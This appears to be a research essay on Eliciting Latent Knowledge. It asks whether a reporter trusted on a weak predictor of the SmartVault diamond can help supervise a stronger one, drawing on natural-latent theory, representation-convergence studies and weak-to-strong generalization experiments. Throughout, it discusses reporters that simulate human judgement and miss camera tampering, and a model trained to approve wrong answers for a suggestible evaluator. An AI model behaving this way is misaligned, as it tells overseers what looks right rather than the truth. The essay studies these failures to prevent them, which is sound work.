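A predictor that is weak because it forecasts poorly violates the theorem's assumption that both agents make the same predictions. If it treats every coin as fair, the batches are already independent in its model. It needs no latent, and nothing inside it determines the type of coin. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the agents' predictions about X₁ and X₂ match exactly.

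But the agents don't have to agree about anything else. A predictor could be limited to one vault and still qualify if it forecasts the camera and scale readings as well as people do. Narrow range is therefore a much less harmful weakness than inaccuracy.

Mediation is easy to satisfy for a predictor's whole internal state, but usually not for a single variable u. For example, if a network reads the first half of a video and forecasts the second half, any layer that all the information must pass through satisfies mediation.

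Redundancy is the serious difficulty in the vault. Let X₁ be the picture and X₂ the scale reading, and suppose the diamond is in the room in half of all situations. In 1 situation in 10,000, a thief has taken it and put a photograph over the lens. If the scale is always right, "the diamond is in the room" satisfies mediation exactly, and the picture leaves only about 0.0014 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is an excellent natural latent by the theorem's standards.

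But Bob may use X₁, which here is the picture, as his latent. A predictor whose only relevant variable is "diamond on screen" could therefore meet all the conditions. The remaining 0.0014 bits of uncertainty come entirely from the thefts the owner wants to detect. If redundancy held exactly, the picture would always show whether the diamond was there, and the owner wouldn't need a reporter.

Wentworth and Lorell offer one reason to expect natural latents in small predictors. They have an intuition, not a theorem, that a system with limited room to carry information from one part of its task to another should tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary. In their main example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, and the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. To forecast the second batch from the first, a predictor can forget the order of the flips and keep only the number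 of heads, which takes about 10 bits instead of 1,000. That number is a very good guide to the coin's bias.

A predictor with room for only one bit could record whether most flips were heads. The two batches agree on this about 98% of the time, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. But the majority doesn't explain both batches, because a predictor that relied on it would forecast about 75% heads whether the coin landed heads 55% or 95% of the time. So although limiting a predictor's size can push it towards the concept people want, a tighter limit can push it past that concept to a cruder one.

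### Not every mind has every concept

Wentworth allows that a mind may lack some natural abstractions. In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which introduces his research plan, he gives the example of a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island that never encounters snow and so has no concept of it. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that no two are arbitrarily similar. That would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples, provided they already have the concept.

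This leaves open whether a weak predictor has the concept at all. Discreteness also doesn't rule out the wrong label, because "diamond on screen" may be a natural abstraction too.

Other contributors to the discussion doubt that even people converge on the same concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was a refuge in case of trouble, though it was sometimes imaginary. Legal concepts change with people's purposes. American landowners owned the air above their land to an indefinite height until aeroplanes made that impractical. One contributor accepts that small summaries are useful for prediction but doesn't accept that there is a unique natural set of them. These examples are less worrying for diamonds than for ownership or justice, since a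 diamond's weight and hardness don't depend on anyone's purposes.

### Do networks converge as they improve?

Whether learners converge is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied by comparing many trained networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances.

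Their measure checks whether a vision model and a language model group the same items together, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it finds the 10 other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and the 10 other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption. The picture's score is the fraction of those captions that belong to the 10 similar pictures, so three matches give 0.3. The overall score is the average across all pictures, and chance would give about 0.01.

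Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better tended to have representations more like those of vision models. They also compared 78 vision models with one another. The models that could do more tasks had more similar representations, while the weak models' representations varied.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes for networks converging on common representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and larger networks may have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. All three are reasons to doubt that a weak predictor would have the common concepts. Huh and colleagues also exclude special-purpose systems, which may do better with shortcuts detached from reality. A predictor for one vault might be such a system.

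Agreement was small in any case. The best score between language and vision was 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that much of the disagreement between vision and language models is real. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. With more cars in the collection, a vision model might choose one in the same pose while a language model chose a caption about the same make. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

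Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. This is discouraging for the vault example, because a diamond and a good replica belong to the same broad category by almost any visual standard.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models still agree more with vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend no longer held for recent ones when improvement was measured on reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models when the captions are clean and informative.

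A network's depth and width can also inflate similarity scores. After correcting for this in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that the trend with scale mostly disappeared from measures of overall similarity but remained in measures based on neighbours. Larger models agreed more on which examples were close together, but not on how close. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues explain such conflicts by showing that the measures test different standards of agreement. They find that the training procedure and objective determine which standards separate training runs reliably meet.

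How widely a model's representation is shared can depend much more on its training objective than on its size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text encoder with 109 million parameters that agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times larger did. Architecture may matter too. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), architecture predicted similarity better than the source of the training data did by one measure, but the neighbour measure was inconclusive.

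Most of these studies compare how networks arrange examples. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that this doesn't settle what the networks' variables are about. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers a more direct test. It takes the direction that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a certain word, rotates it to fit a model that also processes images, and adds it to one region of an image. The second model then names a different object there. This is good evidence that the two models use some concepts in similar ways, at least for objects with common names.

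Little of this work involves predictors like the one in the SmartVault. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that convergence among models that forecast the results of actions is largely unexplored.

### Olah's curve

Agreement among networks could also grow while their concepts became less familiar to people. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has suggested that both things happen, at different stages. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's account of conversations with him, describes a curve of interpretability against capability with four stages:

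1. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand.
2. Somewhat stronger models are harder. They lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite track the real thing.
3. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisper and easier to recognise.
4. Beyond that, the concepts stay crisp but become alien.

If this is right, a weak predictor could be the worst place to start looking for human concepts. The one-bit coin predictor shows how a confused concept might arise. It has a variable related to the coin's bias, but too little capacity to distinguish coins that people would.

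Hubinger presents the curve as his own interpretation of Olah's views and reports little evidence for it. Olah found that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was more interpretable than AlexNet, an older, less accurate one. But InceptionV1 has only about a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. The comparison suggests that accuracy helps interpretability, but it gives no reason to think that the smaller of two networks will have more confused concepts.

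### Agreement with human judgements

A better test of familiarity is to compare networks with people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used a set of 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people who saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. The choice is easy for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of such disagreements, even an ideal predictor of people's choices could be right only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

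For each network, the researchers found which two of the three pictures it represented most similarly and treated the third as its choice. They then looked at what distinguished the networks that agreed with people.

| What varied | Relation to agreement with people |
| --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | None that the researchers could observe |
| Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Very weak (correlation of 0.099) |
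| Architecture, with the same training objective | Little effect |
| Training objective, with the same architecture | Substantial effect |
| Training on larger and more varied data, or on images with text | Better agreement, especially after a linear adjustment |

The findings on size and accuracy come mainly from networks trained on ImageNet, but two other sets of human judgements gave similar results. More training data didn't always mean more agreement with people. After the researchers adjusted each network's representation to fit human choices, the best networks, all trained on very large collections, agreed with people on 60% to 61.5% of new cases. The image-and-text models among them did about equally well, though the number of images they had seen ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion. The researchers doubt that still larger collections would close the gap. Networks trained on EcoSet,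 a collection designed to suit human perception, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet.

These results only partly fit Olah's curve. As expected from the curve, AlexNet was among the worst networks at matching individual human concepts after the adjustment. But so were the EfficientNets, which are far more accurate classifiers than AlexNet. Agreement also depended on the concept, with food and animals much easier to recover than royal or sports-related objects. So a single score for how humanlike a predictor is would be a poor guide to its concept of a diamond.

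Later work trained networks directly to agree with people. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) used 4.7 million human similarity judgements and found in preliminary experiments that making representations more humanlike could make them less useful for other tasks. A method that also preserved the network's own local arrangement of examples avoided this, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) reports that it improved both agreement with people and performance on several vision tasks. The trade-off is some evidence that learning well isn't enough to produce humanlike concepts. Because the method relies on human judgements, a predictor trained this way would inherit the problems of labels.

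Another limitation of the odd-one-out test is that all its examples are photographs of recognisable things, so a network could match every human choice without distinguishing an object from a picture of it.

### Simple to inspect or familiar?

How much this bears on trust depends on what "weaker" means. Small size alone seems to be no reason for or against trust, since size had no visible relation to agreement with people and a small encoder could outdo much larger models. Limited competence is a mild reason against trust, because weak vision models resembled one another less and a predictor that forecasts badly doesn't meet the translatability theorem's assumptions. Narrow training is the most worrying kind of weakness if it leaves out the evidence that distinguishes the diamond from its picture, but it may do no harm if it leaves out only what happens outside the vault.

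The comparison between a translator and a human simulator still favours small predictors, but it concerns how simple the translation is once the concept exists. A small model is also easier to take apart, but that is different from having familiar concepts. Linear regression, the first stage of Olah's curve, shows the difference. A regression that estimates house prices from floor area and age is easy to understand because people chose and named its inputs. A regression that estimates whether a diamond is present from a million pixels is just as simple mathematically, but its coefficient for the pixel in row 412, column 230 doesn't correspond to any human concept, even though it is easy to read.

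Conversely, a large model trained on images and text may have a very humanlike concept of a diamond spread over thousands of neurons, where nobody has found it. Someone choosing a first predictor would have to check separately that its training included varied evidence about diamonds, which makes the concept likely, and that its network is small enough for people to discover when the concept is missing.

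## Does trust in the weaker predictor carry over to a stronger one?

Suppose people have a small predictor, M_1, with a variable u for the diamond, and after many checks they rightly trust a reporter, R_1, that reads u. M_1 is too weak to forecast the results of the complicated plans that worry the vault's owner. Trusting R_1 is therefore useful only if it helps people get a correct reporter for a stronger predictor, M_2, more than their own labels would.

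### What the detour adds

Using M_1 to label M_2's training cases has advantages over having people label them. If R_1 outputs "yes" for a puzzling video, engineers can trace the answer back through the network, force u to 0 and see what changes, which nobody can do with a human labeller. R_1 can also label a billion videos, and it always gives the same video the same answer. M_1 can attach a probability such as 0.83 to an answer when a person would only say "fairly sure". These probabilities help only if M_1 is well calibrated, meaning that things it gives an 83% chance happen about 83% of the time. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that relate a strong model's calibration to that of the weak model supervising it.

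Consistency also has a disadvantage. A tired labeller's errors are mostly random, but if M_1 mistakes a glass replica for a diamond whenever the light comes from the left, another model can learn that pattern.

M_1 may also contain information that its labellers don't have, for instance if it combines more sensor readings than anyone could watch. But people's reasons for trusting u still come from the cases they could check.

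### A reporter that simulates the weaker predictor

Engineers can use R_1's answers as labels for the new reporter, R_2. Let W(v, a) be R_1's answer when M_1 receives the video v and the actions a. R_2 could directly translate M_2's internal state z, or it could compute W(v(z), a), the answer R_1 would have given. The labels are values of W, so a reporter that computes W makes no errors in training. The direct translator's answers count as errors whenever M_1 is wrong and M_2 is right, which are the cases people wanted a stronger predictor for.

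This objection is an inference from Christiano and colleagues' argument about the human simulator, with M_1 in place of the person. M_1's small size, which makes it easy to inspect, may also make it easier to simulate than a person. In the invented figures used earlier, a human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits, and the direct translator for a predictor with 10,000 variables takes 240,000. If M_1 is that predictor and takes another 300,000 bits to describe, a reporter that simulates both M_1 and R_1 takes 540,000. A direct translator for M_2 reaches that size when M_2 has 25,000 variables, and reaches the human simulator's size only at 48,000.

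### Extrapolating to better evaluators

Engineers might hope to avoid this by training the reporter on a series of increasingly accurate supervisors, so that it learns what the series converges on. The Alignment Research Center received several proposals of this kind for human evaluators. Let H(n) be the judgement of the nth evaluator in a series that eventually converges on the truth, perhaps because each evaluator has had more time to investigate than the last. The trainers use H(1), H(2), ..., H(N) and hope the reporter generalizes to the truth.

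The Center replied that the reporter might learn H(M) for some M larger than N. H(M) is a better evaluator than any in the training data, but it may still miss some kinds of tampering. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating directly, training does not favour the translator.

One way to prevent this is to tag every label with its n. A reporter then has to reproduce each evaluator's mistakes. Simulating H(M) alone would get these wrong, so the reporter does better by learning how the judgements change with n. But the simplest way to do that may be to model the process that produced the labels. If that process only produced tags from 1 to 10, the most likely explanation for a tag of 1,000 may be a typing error, and the reporter could answer accordingly. The same objection applies if the evaluators are predictors M_1 to M_N instead of people.

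Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, motivated partly by the ELK problem. They attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, then name a better evaluator when they use the model. In one experiment, they trained a language model on political writing labeled with one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then gave it the label "UNBIASED", which was not in the training data. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its paired responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training on the same texts without labels. The original model scored 82.0% when asked to be unbiased, so the labels reversed just under half of the drop caused by the biased training. The judge belonged to the same model family as the system that wrote the training texts, and the researchers treat the figures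 as showing only the direction of the effect.

In the other experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. The reward for approving a wrong answer was between 0.5 and 1.5, and the reward for rejecting it was 1. The model also received a label indicating how suggestible the evaluator was. When the label indicated an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. Three of the nine training runs didn't produce this improvement.

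These are small tests, and the addition experiment is easier than the vault in one important way. Whenever s was below 1, training already rewarded the honest answer more, so the new label extended a pattern the model had seen. In the vault, no evaluator would reward a reporter for revealing a theft that every evaluator misses.

### When a stronger predictor changes its method

In the sequence proposal, people still supply the labels, so M_1's mistakes don't get into them. But because training keeps R_2 close to R_1, the proposal relies on M_2 working in much the same way as M_1.

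The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor with more than one "mode", or basic way of predicting. In the Game of Life, one mode tracks individual cells and another tracks gliders, the moving patterns that cells can form. There may be no obvious halfway point between them. A predictor can nevertheless move from one to the other gradually by averaging their forecasts:

forecast = (1 − w) · forecast from cells + w · forecast from gliders.

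As training raises w from 0 to 1, the forecasts change smoothly. The reporter can't change as smoothly, because a direct translator for the glider mode is a separate component that is as complicated when w is 0.01 as when w is 0.9. At first the reporter can ignore the new mode. Once it can't, training adds whatever is simplest. If the new mode has 60,000 variables, translating it takes 1,240,000 bits by the earlier invented formula. A human simulator takes fewer, so training adds the simulator.

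The result is a mixed reporter, which translates directly when the relevant knowledge is in the old mode and simulates a person when that knowledge is in the new mode. People who tested it only on situations that M_2 still handled in the old way would find nothing wrong. Smaller steps between predictors would not help either, because a translator cannot be divided among them.

The Center considers a possible solution. A predictor that uses both modes might need to convert between them, as when it follows gliders across empty space but needs the individual cells to work out a collision. The reporter could then reuse that conversion. But the Center is concerned with cases where converting between the modes is more complicated than predicting with either one. In those cases, a predictor might improve its forecasts more by refining the new mode than by learning to convert.

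The argument shows that the extension step can fail, but not that real training often produces such jumps. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts society from unfamiliar principles about memes, without referring to what any individual believes. A reporter that had learned to read variables for individual people would have nothing to read in this system. It is more plausible that a stronger predictor would keep some representation of solid objects, such as a diamond in a vault, because so many of its forecasts depend on them.

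### Do students copy their supervisors' mistakes?

Experiments on training a strong model with a weak model's answers give some idea of how often imitation happens in practice. Collin Burns, who had led the work on contrast-consistent search, and a team at OpenAI replaced the weak human supervisor with a weak model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used language models from the GPT-4 family and followed three steps:

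1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task, and collect its answers to new questions.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the ceiling, or the best that the student could have done.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

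A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of experiment in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 language tasks. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The PGR for these averages is 3.3/7.1, or about 0.46.

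| Task in Burns and colleagues' study | PGR with ordinary training | PGR with changes to the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language tasks, with a GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4 | About 50% | Nearly 80%, with a bonus for confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% for models close in size | Higher, with intermediate models |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | About 30–40%, with extra training on the replies and stopping at the best moment |

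The bonus rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the supervisor's. The 30–40% isn't achievable in practice because the researchers used correct labels to choose the best moment to stop training.

The experiment with intermediate models is the closest to a sequence of predictors. A small model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for a larger one, for three rounds. This helped with chess, but only a little with language tasks in early tests, and not at all with people's preferences. In a vision test in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened, which also favours small steps. But Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with the size of the student on language tasks.

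In many cases the students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training on language tasks at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is evidence against the worry that a stronger predictor will simply simulate a weaker one.

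Burns and colleagues warn that this may be too optimistic about human supervision, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, whereas their students weren't explicitly trained to imitate weak models before the experiment. The warning matters less for supervision by M_1, since M_2 has no special reason to contain a model of M_1. Burns and colleagues also point out that a student with unlimited data should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of 0. R_1's ability to label a billion videos is one of the attractions of the detour, but that much data could remove one of the limits that kept the student from copying R_1.

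### Which mistakes pass through

Theoretical work, mostly on much simpler models, examines those limits. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations into three kinds: the student can represent more than its teacher, its training penalises complexity more, or its training stops early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses early stopping and finds that the student learns the teacher's main patterns while the rest of the student barely changes. The bottleneck paper adds that a student with only a few examples may be unable to reproduce its teacher exactly, even if it is the same kind of model and is trained until it stops improving.

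*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a linear student inherits those of its supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, three features of a situation, a, b and c, are each +1 or −1 at random. The supervisor's answer is 2a + b + c. The student can use only a and b, so with unlimited data it learns 2a + b. The table gives the average squared errors for two possible truths.

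| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a/2 + c | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −a/2 − c | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student filters out c in both cases. This makes it worse than its supervisor if the first answer is correct and better if the second is. Neither the supervisor's answers nor the student's differ between the two cases, so people need some correct labels to distinguish them, however much unlabelled data they have. Li and Cai prove that the number needed can be modest and that it depends on how many directions of error remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

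This offers little reassurance if M_2 can represent everything M_1 can, because M_2 can then also represent M_1's mistakes. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) distinguishes noise in the teacher's answers, which a student can filter out, from features the teacher lacks, which limit the student's performance. A weak predictor with a variable for "diamond on screen" but none for the diamond itself lacks a feature. If it supervises M_2, training penalises M_2's reporter for distinguishing the diamond from its image on screen.

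A student also tends to gain less from a supervisor that is similar to it. Goel and colleagues measured similarity by how much more often the two models agreed than would be expected from their accuracy. Across tasks, similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's gain, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. In a sequence of predictors, the reporter is easier to adapt between neighbours that work similarly, but those neighbours may gain less from each other.

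Goel and colleagues also compared each student with the ceiling model. When the ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so training on weak answers had brought out knowledge that the supervisor didn't have. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned something from the weaker model. Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that also holds for predictors, agreement between M_2 and M_3 would be weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between two less capable predictors.

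### Accuracy is not a test of matching concepts

All these experiments compare answers with correct labels, so they don't show whether the student's internal variables match human concepts. Suppose M_1's reporter is right in 95% of test cases and the ceiling is 100%. Suppose also that tampering occurs in 1 case in 10,000 and that R_2 has learned "diamond on screen". R_2 then misses every theft hidden by tampering but is right in all other cases, so its accuracy is 99.99% and its PGR is 0.998.

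A model can also contain the correct concept despite a disappointing PGR. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on correct labels to read the right answer from the large models' activations. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original models, 78% on models trained on weak labels, and 82% on models trained fully on correct labels. The 78% was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the weakly trained models' own answers. Training on a weak supervisor's answers had made the correct concept easier to read, even though the student still copied some of the mistakes. But training the probes required correct labels, which people don't have for the cases that fool them.

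### How much has to carry over?

Christiano and colleagues ask the reporter R_2 to answer only questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer, a restriction they call "narrow elicitation". R_2 doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. If it had to translate everything M_2 knows, trust in a small predictor would be a very modest beginning.

In one example, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people questioning it believe the cause is miasma, or bad air. Narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to teach them about viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party in a way that people would normally explain by miasma, the reporter should answer that miasma was present, because something real is producing the pattern that the word refers to. But if a terrorist gets the guest list and poisons everyone on it, people might again conclude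 that there was miasma. The reporter should answer that there wasn't, because the pattern has a different cause and only happens to look the same.

Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a serious failure, since the concept is too vague for many questions about it to have definite answers. The diamond is a clearer case. If a thief replaces it with a perfect copy by a method nobody could understand, the reporter doesn't have to describe the method and may even attribute the change to chance. But it must not answer that the stone looks the same because it has been there all along.

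They think this could be enough to use a powerful AI safely. As long as people can tell that they are safe and free to go on learning, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their future selves. But if someone changed people's values through a series of carefully chosen advertisements, a narrow reporter might give no warning, because people couldn't distinguish the plan from ordinary random influences.

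Under the narrow standard, people have to match fewer of the weaker predictor's concepts, perhaps only a few such as "diamond", "room" and "camera", but each match must be just as reliable. The poisoned party example also shows a limit to trust in M_1. If both M_1 and the people who checked it would mistake poison for miasma, neither can supply the correct label, and R_2 can answer correctly only by reading M_2's own representation of the poison.
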